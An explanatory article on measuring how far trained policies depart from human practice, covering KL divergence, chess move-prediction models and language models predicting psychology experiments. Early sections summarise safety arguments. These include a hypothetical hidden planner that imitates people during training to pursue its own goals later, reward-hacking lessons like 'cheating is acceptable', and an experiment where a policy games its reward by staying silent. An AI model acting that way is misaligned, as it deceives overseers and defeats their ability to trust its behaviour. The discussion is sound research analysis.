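# Measuring how far a trained policy's strategies depart from human practice

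## What is being measured, and against which reference

In reinforcement learning, a machine attempts a task, a scoring rule (the reward function) grades the attempt, and an update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nothing in this procedure refers to how people do the task. After many rounds, the machine may play chess, walk or write code much as a person would, or it may use methods that no person does. Researchers in several fields have built measures to tell which has happened.

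The object being measured is a policy, the rule that gives a system's probability of taking each action in each situation. This rule is now usually a neural network. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Running a policy through one attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions.

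The chief alternative is imitation learning. According to Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning trains on a reward, while imitation learning trains on the discrepancy between the machine's behaviour and an expert's demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats whatever the person did in each recorded situation as the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that the training error covers only situations the expert encountered. Once the clone acts for itself, its own actions can lead it into other situations, where it may do badly. This weakness matters for measurement too, because a policy can look human in replay, where researchers test it on histories that people produced, and strange in closed-loop evaluation, where its earlier actions affect the situations it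 faces.

Large language models go through both kinds of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, which is imitation of a sort. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning toward answers that people like, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. Instruction tuning is still imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that with reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own graded attempts "instead of someone else's examples".

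### The imitation argument and the reply to it

Psychologists who use language models as stand-ins for human participants need to know how closely the models match people, but the more pressing reason to measure that distance comes from AI safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a system that imitates people well would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept everyone's death. A system that did both would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human" and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. In their view, anyone who concludes otherwise should explain carefully how training a system to be indistinguishable from people goes wrong.

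Cohen and Hutter answer six such accounts. In one, taken from Krueger, "do X as well as possible" is a simpler pattern than "do X as a person would", so a learner might settle on the simpler pattern and pursue X by inhuman means. They reply that a predictor has to fit the whole record, and that even painstaking human effort is easy to tell from optimal planning. In another, adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, a hidden planner inside the network imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. They reply that during training such a planner would only approve an imitation that another part of the network already computes, and that training would replace it with something simpler or more useful.

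This argument is fairly persuasive for situations the record covers but less so for new ones. The best counter-argument comes from a paper Cohen himself co-wrote. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observe that an imitator in an unfamiliar setting cannot rule out every action the demonstrator would never take, so it has to assign some probability to such actions. Sampling from the imitator will rarely produce them, but reinforcement learning can find the ones that earn reward and make them more likely.

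The systems people build are imitators that have then gone through reinforcement learning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum essay, accepts that training on human-level text creates only weak pressure to go beyond human level, but argues that the danger comes from open-ended reinforcement learning of the underlying model. After such training, the demonstrator's ability no longer limits the policy's performance. *What Broke & Why* says the limit becomes whatever the reward can score as good, but warns that the base model's own latent ceiling is harder to shift.

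Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes a language model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant, which remains recognisably human-like. They think this may not last. Networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman play in chess and Go without human demonstrations, so reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that isn't learned from people. The authors expect much larger post-training runs to make models less like their base, but they had not noticed their account becoming less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

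*RL creates split personas* suggests instead that the change is local. If a training environment rewards cheating, the model learns a general lesson, that cheating is acceptable, and a conditional one, that cheating is acceptable in situations like this. Training in other environments weakens or cancels the general lesson, but part of the conditional one survives. If that is right, a researcher who averages over ordinary conversations could find almost no departure from human conduct in a model that departs badly in a few kinds of situation. To detect the departure, the researcher would have to test the model in situations like those it was trained in.

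### Actions, plans and results

"Departure from human practice" can refer to a policy's single actions, its whole plans, its results, or the situations it reaches, and a policy can depart in one of these but not another. Suppose a policy drives a delivery van. Every turn it makes may be one that drivers make every day, while the whole route is one that no driver has taken, and the parcels still reach the same addresses. Someone who compares single actions or results will call this policy ordinary, but someone who compares whole plans will call it new. A van that follows the usual route but once cuts across a lawn has a familiar plan with one unusual action. A mathematical proof can reach a new result using only textbook steps. Small differences in action can also build up until a policy spends its time in situations people seldom enter, and comparing actions alone will not reveal this.

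Measuring departure also requires choosing which people to compare the policy with. If the reference group includes everyone from beginners to masters, a policy that plays well will differ from it simply by playing well. Comparing the policy with people of one skill level helps separate strange choices from those that are only better or worse. Experts are the natural reference for a system that outperforms most people, but there are few of them and their records are limited, so an action's absence from those records is weak evidence that experts would reject it.

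For language models, the usual reference is the base model. It is convenient because it gives an exact probability for any continuation of any text. There is also some reason to treat it as a proxy for people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that base models predict participants' answers in psychology experiments better than their post-trained versions do. However, the base model is still a model of people and has its own errors.

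### Four quantities and one small example

Suppose people facing a decision with three options choose the first 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. We can compare a policy that always takes the first option with one that chooses at random in exactly the same proportions as people.

The match rate is the chance that the policy and a randomly drawn person do the same thing. It is 60% for the policy that always takes the first option. For the copy, which chooses the three options as often as people do (60%, 30% and 10% of the time), it is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%, so the perfect imitation matches people less often than the policy that never varies. Move-matching accuracy, a related measure common in research on games, compares only a model's top choice with what each person did, so both policies score 60%.

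An action's surprisal, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reference gives it. Here the three options have surprisals of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. The policy that always takes the first option has a mean surprisal of 0.51. The copy's mean is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90. Again the copy appears to depart further from human practice, because people sometimes do uncommon things and the copy does them just as often.

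What is missing is variety. Entropy is the mean surprisal of a policy's actions under its own probabilities: zero for a policy that always does the same thing, 0.90 for people in this example. Subtracting it from the mean surprisal under the reference gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(policy‖people) = Σ policy(a) · ln [policy(a) / people(a)]

The sum runs over the actions a. The KL divergence is 0.51 − 0 = 0.51 nats for the unvarying policy and 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for the copy. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it is the only one of the four measures that identifies the copy as human.

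KL divergence also has a direction. KL(people‖policy) averages over what people do, and measures how much more surprising human choices are under the policy than under the human distribution. The unvarying policy gives no probability to options that make up 40% of human choices, so this divergence is infinite. If the policy instead takes the options 98%, 1% and 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.96, compared with 0.42 in the other direction. Roughly, KL(policy‖people) is large when a policy does things people rarely do, and KL(people‖policy) is large when it neglects things people often do. The first is closer to what the safety argument is about, while behaviour cloning minimises the second.

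| Policy | Match with a random person | Mean surprisal | Own entropy | KL(policy‖people) | KL(people‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 60% | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | infinite |
| First option 98%, others 1% each | 59% | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Exact copy of people | 46% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the third option | 10% | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | infinite |
| Copy of people, but 5% on an option nobody took | 44% | infinite | 1.05 | infinite | 0.05 |

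### When the policy does something no person did

The last row is the most important case, and the measures handle it worst. The policy takes a fourth option, which no recorded person ever took, one time in twenty and copies people the rest of the time. The match rate hardly changes. KL(people‖policy) is only 0.05 nats because it averages over what people do, and people never take the fourth option. KL(policy‖people) is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the policy took the fourth option once in a million tries.

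An infinite KL divergence would be correct if people truly never took an action that the policy takes, but a record shows only that nobody has taken it yet. Researchers therefore usually give unseen actions some small probability, either by a fixed rule or by using a human-policy model (a network trained on human records to predict what a person would do). The divergence then depends on the probability assigned. If the reference gives the fourth option a probability of one in a thousand, KL(policy‖people) is 0.15 nats; at one in a million it is 0.49, even though the policy is the same. Because the divergence for actions outside the record largely reflects the reference model's assumptions, it seems wiser to count those actions separately and examine them.

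When a base model is the reference, a policy can be close to the base model in KL divergence, and the base model close to people, without the policy being close to people, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If people never take a particular option, the base model gives it one chance in a thousand, and a policy copies the base model exactly, then KL(policy‖base) is zero and KL(people‖base), the direction that imitation training minimises, can be tiny, yet KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

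One experiment tested the idea on a real language model, Mixtral. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, the unmodified base model played the student, and the teacher earned reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The experimenters capped the policy's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. After a few silences, the base model also predicts more silence, so nearly all of the policy's KL divergence comes at the start. With the 10-nat limit, the policy did this less reliably.

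Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, and conclude that the policy was probably further from human writers than from the base model. That conclusion is a reasonable guess about the training data. The experiment also shows that the average divergence per token can mislead. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average fell, but silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The divergences at each step add up over a trajectory, and the total is the better guide to whether the plan has changed.

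### How much people differ from one another

The distance between a policy and people is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ from each other. In the three-option example, two people drawn at random agree 46% of the time, which is the human-to-human baseline. A policy that agrees with people 44% of the time does so about as often as they agree with each other. A policy that agrees with them 60% of the time does so more often than they agree with each other, which is also a departure from human practice.

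Researchers estimate the baseline in several ways. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) randomly splits the human data in two, twenty times, and uses the average correlation between the halves as the ceiling for any correlation between model and people. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two ceilings. The first is the score of a typical individual, found by comparing each rater with the consensus of the others. The second, stricter ceiling is the reliability of the averaged ratings, which is the score of an ideal model that recovers exactly what the raters have in common. A model that scores between the two predicts the group better than the typical rater does, but it need not resemble any actual rater.

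A low score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents reproduce the effects found in studies of people, and the best agent scored 0.265 out of a maximum of 1. Noise in the human results might have kept even a perfect simulator's score that low, so *HumanStudy-Bench* also simulated a thousand replications by an idealised human population. The agent reached only about 29% of that population's score, so noise alone did not explain the shortfall.

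*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) uses the baseline as a criterion, under which the distance between the machine and a person should fall within the distribution of distances between people on the same task. This is a sensible minimum, but a policy can meet it and still be unlike people in the aggregate. The policy that always takes the third option, which one person in ten chooses, disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, and so does any human who favours that option. That is unremarkable in one individual, but a million copies of the policy would all take the third option, while only about a tenth of a million people would.

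A human baseline is even harder to compute for whole trajectories. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares AI models with people learning to play games, reports that each player's sequence of actions diverges from every other player's within the first few steps. After that, no two people face the same situation, so there are no matched pairs from which to compute a baseline. A second attempt by the same player does not help, because the player has learned something in between. Repeated play after a person has mastered the rules would give a usable estimate, but by then the learning is over and most of the variation is noise in execution. For long tasks, a human baseline therefore has to come from comparing subgoals or results rather than individual actions, and it will depend on which of these is compared.

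## Chess: models that predict human moves

Chess avoids several of the problems that make human baselines hard to compute. Each decision has a short list of legal moves, and Lichess, a free chess website, records every move of more than a million games a day between people. Every player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time. Chess programs have also been stronger than any person since about 2005, so there are many policies whose strategies might depart from human practice.

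### How Maia works

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks built to predict which move a person of a given rating would play. Most chess programmers instead want to find the best move in a position.

Maia is based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. During play, AlphaZero uses both to guide a tree search, which explores likely continuations before choosing a move. Maia has nine networks of the same kind, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network trains on 12 million human games, adjusting its probabilities toward the move the person made.

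Maia does no search and outputs the move with the highest probability. Adding even a little search cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving the network the last six moves by each side raised accuracy by about 3 points, although in principle a chess player needs only the current position.

For the test, the researchers drew 10,000 new games per band, with both players in the same band. They dropped each side's first five moves, because many people know openings by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, because players short of time may move almost at random. That left about 500,000 positions per band. These filters reduce noise in the score, but they also mean it can't detect whether a policy departs from human play in the opening or when short of time.

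### Why stronger engines are not steadily more or less human

The researchers compared Maia with Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches very large numbers of continuations, and Leela, an open-source copy of AlphaZero. Stockfish matched the human move 33–41% of the time, Leela at most 46%, and Maia 46–53%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the rating band it had trained on.

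In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison on the Maia test games with their own newer model. The table gives move-matching accuracy for three groups of players.

| Model | Players up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
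| Leela 3700 | 40.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Depth is how far ahead Stockfish may search, and the numbers after Leela are internal ratings that don't correspond to Lichess ones.

One might expect a weakened engine to play like a club player, and accuracy to fall as the engine gets stronger. That isn't what happens. In the 2020 test, Stockfish's best score was 39% at depth 1, 35% at depth 5 and 41% at depth 15. Leela climbed from 26% to 46% as it trained, which is unsurprising given that its earliest versions move almost at random. But when Tang and colleagues tested four versions with internal ratings from 1500 to 3700, their average scores were 44.5%, 43.6%, 44.0% and 44.4%. (The two studies disagree about individual versions. Leela 2200 never passed 37% in the first and averaged 44%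 in the second, so the networks or settings must have differed.)

Engines match human moves only where people play well. Engines and people both play to win, so they agree on recaptures and other obvious moves. Once an engine finds all of these, extra strength mostly changes its choices in positions where people disagree or overlook the main idea, and a better move there may be closer to the usual human choice or further from it. Weakening an engine doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Even at depth 1, Stockfish predicts the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players. CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, describes the weakened versions as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added.

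Human mistakes in chess are partly predictable. CSSLab found that Maia predicts the exact move in more than a quarter of gross blunders, such as giving away a queen. No model could do this if weak players were simply strong players who sometimes blundered at random.

Strong engines differ in how they play. The strongest Leela chose the same move as Maia 1900 in 63% of positions, but agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 in only 47%. Chess commentators likewise found AlphaZero's style more human than that of older engines. Similarity to one engine is therefore a poor test of whether a policy is unlike people.

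### From Maia-2 to Maia-3

Maia's nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions can be erratic. They may predict that players rated 1300 will find a move, players rated 1400 will miss it and players rated 1500 will find it again. Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rises steadily with rating in 1% of positions for Maia and 27% for Maia-2. This improvement matters more for measurement than Maia-2's two-point gain in accuracy, because a researcher can now change the rating and hold everything else fixed.

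*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a model that treats chess as a language and predicts the next move from the sequence of moves so far. It also predicts how long the human player will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times correlate with real ones at 0.70, and it resigns in 86% of the positions where people did.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the current leader, which was released in May 2026. The model represents the board as 64 squares and learns how they relate to one another, such as how a rook's square relates to the others on its file. It also takes the previous seven positions as input, and adding earlier ones brought no significant gain. All the scores below come from the same 884,049 positions in fast games.

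| Model | Parameters | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest rating band) | 92 million | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | no | 56.6% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

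Maia-2 was trained on slower games than these, which may explain its small lead over Maia here. GPT-3.5 is a general language model that was not designed to play chess.

Zhang and colleagues put Allie online with and without search, and these and other test versions played 7,483 games against people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it, when it searched more in positions where people would think longer. That is a gap of nearly 400 rating points, though the two versions' accuracy in the table differs by only 0.2 percentage points. Part of the reason is that search improves prediction only for players rated 2300 and above, so the gain shrinks when averaged over all players. One blunder can also decide a game while hardly changing an average over forty moves. Replay accuracy can therefore fail to show a difference that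 is obvious in closed-loop play.

### How much of the gap is human variability

Even a perfect model of human players would not reach 100% accuracy, because players of equal rating choose different moves in the same position. CSSLab notes that even the same person might choose differently on seeing a position twice. In the earlier example with three options, the highest possible accuracy was 60%. Nobody can measure the highest possible accuracy directly, because the vast majority of positions occur only once.

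The human-to-human baseline can still be estimated roughly. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports how often each model's top choice matches the move the person played, and the average probability the model gives that move. On Allie's test games, Allie's figures are 56% and 44%. If Allie's probabilities were exactly those of people, two people of the same rating would also agree 44% of the time, since both quantities would equal the sum of the squared probabilities. If its probabilities are correct on average but miss some of what guides players, people agree somewhat more often than that.

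Siu and Istead also found that the top choice of a recent Leela network, without search, matches people's moves 41% of the time. This is close to the estimated rate at which people match each other, but it doesn't mean Leela plays like an ordinary player. A policy that always plays its top choice can match people at least 56% of the time, as Allie does. Leela is also well behind Allie when both models sample moves from their own probabilities, matching people 31% of the time compared with Allie's 44%.

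Some of the variation in human moves comes from differences between players, and models of individual players can capture part of it. The first such models, in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), improved on Maia only for people with about 5,000 recorded games, which would take a typical player around 1,000 hours to play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needed only 20 games per player. They adapted Maia-2 to a set of prototype players with long records, then started each new player's model from the most similar prototype. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%.

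Enlarging the network brings diminishing returns. Maia-3 gained 1.2 points when it grew from 5 to 23 million parameters, and another 0.5 when it grew to 79 million. Known improvements might recover a handful of the 43 points that Maia-3 still misses. Most of the rest is probably human variability, at least for a model given only the board, the ratings and a few earlier positions. But this is an inference from diminishing returns, and a better design could prove it wrong. Allie's accuracy could also have been mistaken for the limit before Maia-3 exceeded it.

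### Turning the predictor into a yardstick

A model that predicts human moves can also score a policy that wasn't trained to imitate people. The policy chooses a move in each of a set of positions from human games, and each move's score is its surprisal under Maia at a chosen rating.

A policy's mean surprisal over many positions should be compared with the mean for human moves. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the mean surprisal, so the moves people actually played had a mean surprisal of about 1.40 nats. A policy that averages well above 1.40 on the same positions is choosing moves that people seldom choose, while one well below it is more predictable than people are.

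A single extraordinary move can have little effect on average surprisal. A move to which Maia assigns a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9, but it raises the mean over a 40-move game by only about 0.14. Such moves need to be counted separately, like actions outside the record, and compared with how often people of the same rating play equally rare moves.

The closest existing use is in detecting players who secretly consult an engine during a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes how suspicious play can be defined as systematic deviation from a general model of people or from a model of the player's own past games. Counting how often a player's moves match an engine's has known pitfalls, and one line of work by Regan and collaborators accounts for the position's difficulty and the player's strength.

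Positions from the policy's own games are riskier to score because they may differ from anything in the human record. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie games made of random legal moves and found that its top choice was still legal 99.9% of the time. It is harder to check whether its estimates of human preference are also accurate in such positions, because people rarely play from them.

### The skill confound

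High surprisal has two causes. A policy may choose moves that don't appeal to people, or it may find good moves that people would have played if they had seen them. The skill confound is the mistake of treating the second case as a sign of alien strategy.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rating can matter. It collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. In these positions, Maia-2's top choice was the best move 14% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. The same policy of always playing the best move would therefore look very unusual compared with the weaker players but quite normal compared with the stronger ones.

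The first remedy is to condition on rating. A researcher can compute the policy's mean surprisal at every rating Maia accepts and keep the lowest value, which is the surprisal that no human skill level in the model's range accounts for. The rating setting should not be treated as a model of what weaker players know. Jiao and colleagues could decode 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's internal state almost equally well at every rating. By retraining only its final layer, they raised best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. Changing the rating seems to affect which moves Maia-2 selects far more than what it detects on the board. This is acceptable for measuring departure from human play, which requires only that the predicted move frequencies be right.

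Conditioning on rating is not enough when a policy combines, say, a grandmaster's tactics with a beginner's openings. The other remedy is to compare moves of equal value. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg convert Stockfish's evaluation of a position into a probability of winning, using the results of real games. With the same conversion, one can group the moves that are about as good as the one the policy chose, and ask which of them people prefer. The surprisal then splits into two parts:

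−ln p(a) = −ln p(group) − ln p(a | group)

Suppose three moves are equally good and people play them 60%, 15% and 5% of the time, with the remaining 20% going to worse moves. A policy that plays the third has a surprisal of 3.00 nats. Only 0.22 of this comes from avoiding the worse moves. The other 2.78 comes from choosing the least popular of the three good moves, whereas people average 0.70 when choosing among these three. Plain surprisal is the same in a position with a single good move that only 5% of people find. A policy that plays that move also scores 3.00 nats, but all of it comes from avoiding worse moves.

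Some evidence suggests that Leela differs from people in more than skill. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted positions by how much better the best move was than the second best. Maia's lead over Leela at predicting human moves was about the same throughout, even where at least two moves were nearly equal. If Leela differed from people only in finding hard moves, Maia's lead should have been smaller in those positions.

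Two moves that Stockfish rates the same may not be equally good for a person, if one leads to a quiet position and the other requires ten precise replies. People are sensible to avoid the second, and a policy that plays it may just be able to calculate the replies. Comparing only moves of equal value also leaves out a deep sacrifice that is the only winning move, which is the kind of move people tend to call inhuman.

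### When no person plays at the policy's level

No group of humans is as skilled as the strongest engines. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that Maia-3's response to rating becomes unreliable above about 2600, although its input, a blend between a weak player at 0 and an engine-level player at 5000, can be set to 3500. In Carlson's Lichess data for players rated over 3000, openly labelled bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76–98% before filtering. A "human" reference trained on those unfiltered games would mostly model engines and would rate engine play as normal.

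Carlson's own model, Matilda, first released in June 2026, describes strong play as a correction to ordinary human play. A frozen copy of Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, and Stockfish evaluates each one. A small network then reads both sets of numbers and raises or lowers Maia-3's score for each move. Before training, all the adjustments are zero, so Matilda begins as an exact copy of Maia-3 and anything it learns is a measurable deviation from it. (Researchers working on the board game Diplomacy have likewise kept search close to a human policy, though for the purpose of playing well.)

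On games by verified people, Matilda reduced mean surprisal by about 0.5% for players rated 2500–2600, 4% at 2800–2900, 12% at 2900–3000 and 22% above 3000. In the top group, which contains only 105 players, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.4%, including a small gain from modelling individual style. To find the source of the gain, Carlson trained two smaller versions that differed only in whether they were given Stockfish's evaluations. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. The version with them improved most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely fails to a tactic and the human player avoided it. Strong players appear to consider much the same moves as everyone else and then reject the ones that don't work.

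A similar comparison in Go found no benefit for amateurs and a benefit of about 2% for professionals, both in 2014–15 and in 2025. Professionals couldn't yet study with superhuman programs in 2014–15, so memorised engine moves can't be the whole explanation.

A researcher could use Matilda as a baseline to separate calculation from preference. If Maia-3 gives an engine's move a probability of 1% and Matilda gives it 40%, the surprisal falls from 4.6 to 0.9, and the move is one that the best human players would find by checking their candidates. If both models give it 1%, human-style skill does not explain it. A simpler check is whether the move is on the list of 16 candidates, which contains 99.7% of the moves played by people rated above 3000. An engine that played outside the list in, say, 3% of the same positions would do so ten times as often as those players.

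This measure would still be an extrapolation, because even Matilda has learned only from people and the engine is stronger than all of them. It would also be circular for Stockfish, because the correction uses Stockfish's own evaluations and would make its moves look natural. Carlson found that Leela's evaluations work about as well up to a rating of 3000, so one could use Leela's evaluations when scoring Stockfish and Stockfish's when scoring Leela. An unusual move that remains surprising under both is worth examining closely.

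### Accuracy and the spread of human choices

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette argued in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (May 2026) that move accuracy penalises natural human variety. They proposed comparing the overall distribution of a model's moves with a player's.

Their measure describes each move by the board before and after it, a list of 2,304 numbers. One network compresses this to 128 numbers, a further step reduces those to a point on a flat map, and a 15-by-15 grid divides the map into cells. The result is the share of moves in each cell, for the player and for the model. They compare the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

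JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

Because M includes every move that either side plays, the divergence is always finite, unlike KL divergence, which can become infinite when the policy plays a move that no human played.

They tested it on 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer, Kasparov and Tal. Two samples of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while samples by different players differed by at least 0.101, so the measure distinguishes players. They then adapted Maia-2 to each player and added a tree search. The search cut accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3% but improved the divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. They take this as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of style.

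The objection is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Variety alone should not lower accuracy so much. By Siu and Istead's figures, Allie would drop from 56% to 44% if it sampled its moves as people do, whereas the search took these models down to 26%. The measure also ignores which move belongs to which position, so a model could score well by playing the right mixture of moves in the wrong positions. And since the models chose their moves in positions from the players' own games, half of every description came from human play, whatever the model chose. Sogliuzzo and colleagues themselves warn that part of the gain may come from the search and the compression smoothing the distributions. At 0.101, the average model is still as far from its player as the two most similar players are from each other.

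Mean surprisal addresses the objection with fewer assumptions. It rewards a model for giving the right probability, in each position, to every move people play, including the less common ones. By contrast, the average probability of the human move favours overconfidence, since a model can raise it by putting all its probability on the most popular move. The choice of measure can change which model scores better. Siu and Istead trained two versions of their chess model, and on Allie's test games the version with slightly lower accuracy (54.7% against 55.5%) gave the human moves more probability on average (43.8% against 42.2%).

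Thousands of games pass through the same opening positions, so researchers can compare the recorded moves directly, without a model. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* did this for 26 positions in 2006, also using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In one position, the human games contained seven different moves and the engine games twelve, six of which did not appear in the human games.

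## Psychology experiments: how well language models predict people

Maia predicts people in one game, but a language model can try to predict them in any experiment that can be written out as text. Psychologists now have enough transcripts to test such predictions on hundreds of experiments at once. The largest collection is Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants.

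Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and how they responded. In one experiment, participants read compound words and press E if the word exists in English and R if it doesn't. One participant presses E for "bloodshed" and R for "bunkpunk", but also R for "seaplane", which is a real word. To predict this person well, a model has to assign some probability to the mistake.

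### How the score works

Binz and colleagues give a model the transcript up to a certain response and read off the probability it assigns to what the person did next. The negative logarithm of this probability is the negative log-likelihood, which is the same quantity as surprisal. When a response consists of several tokens, they add up the surprisals of the tokens. They then average over all responses, and a lower average means a better prediction. On average, the score has two parts:

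mean surprisal of human responses = entropy of human responses + KL(people‖model)

The entropy comes from human variability and is the same for every model tested on the same transcripts, so the difference between two models' scores is the difference between their KL divergences. This direction of KL divergence barely increases when a model gives some probability to actions that people never take, so a good score is only weak evidence that the model won't take them.

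### How much post-training changes the fit

The study compares base models from three open families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The researchers measure the gap in each experiment as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The average gap across experiments was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images.

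By convention, even a d of 0.2 counts as small, and these effects are smaller. If surprisals followed a bell curve, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random response under the post-trained model has a higher surprisal than a random response under the base model 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

However, the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models were improving over the same period, so newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives average gaps of 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers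 then overwrites them.

Developers normally format conversations with a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Binz and colleagues left the template out because the models predicted people better without it, so their main results may understate the gap for assistants in their normal format.

In chess, a researcher can choose the reference group by setting Maia's rating. The nearest equivalent here is to begin the transcript with the participant's age, nationality, education and similar details. Doing so barely changed the fit (d between −0.02 and 0.02). Describing a group in the prompt is evidently not enough to make a language model a good reference for the individuals in it.

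### Whether the models are only more certain

Post-trained models might predict people worse simply because they put nearly all their probability on one answer. In the earlier example, people choose three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model that sharpens these proportions to 98%, 1% and 1% has a log loss of 1.85 nats instead of 0.90, but its accuracy stays at 60% because it still ranks the most common choice first.

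Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of answers. The post-trained models were also less accurate, so post-training must have changed their top choices, not just their confidence. Greater confidence can't be the only cause of the gap, but it could still account for much of it. A stricter test would adjust each model's confidence to fit people as well as possible before comparing the models.

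*HumanDec* (2026), a study of how people classify images, did calibrate its models before comparing them. In both model pairs, the version post-trained for making decisions predicted people better than the base version. One of the post-trained models still predicted people better without the images, so part of its lead came from its general pattern of answers. Two pairs are too few to overturn the Psych-201 result, but they suggest it may not hold for every kind of post-training.

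### Training on human choices

Post-training can also improve the fit if its target is human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original ones, and counted only errors in predicting human responses.

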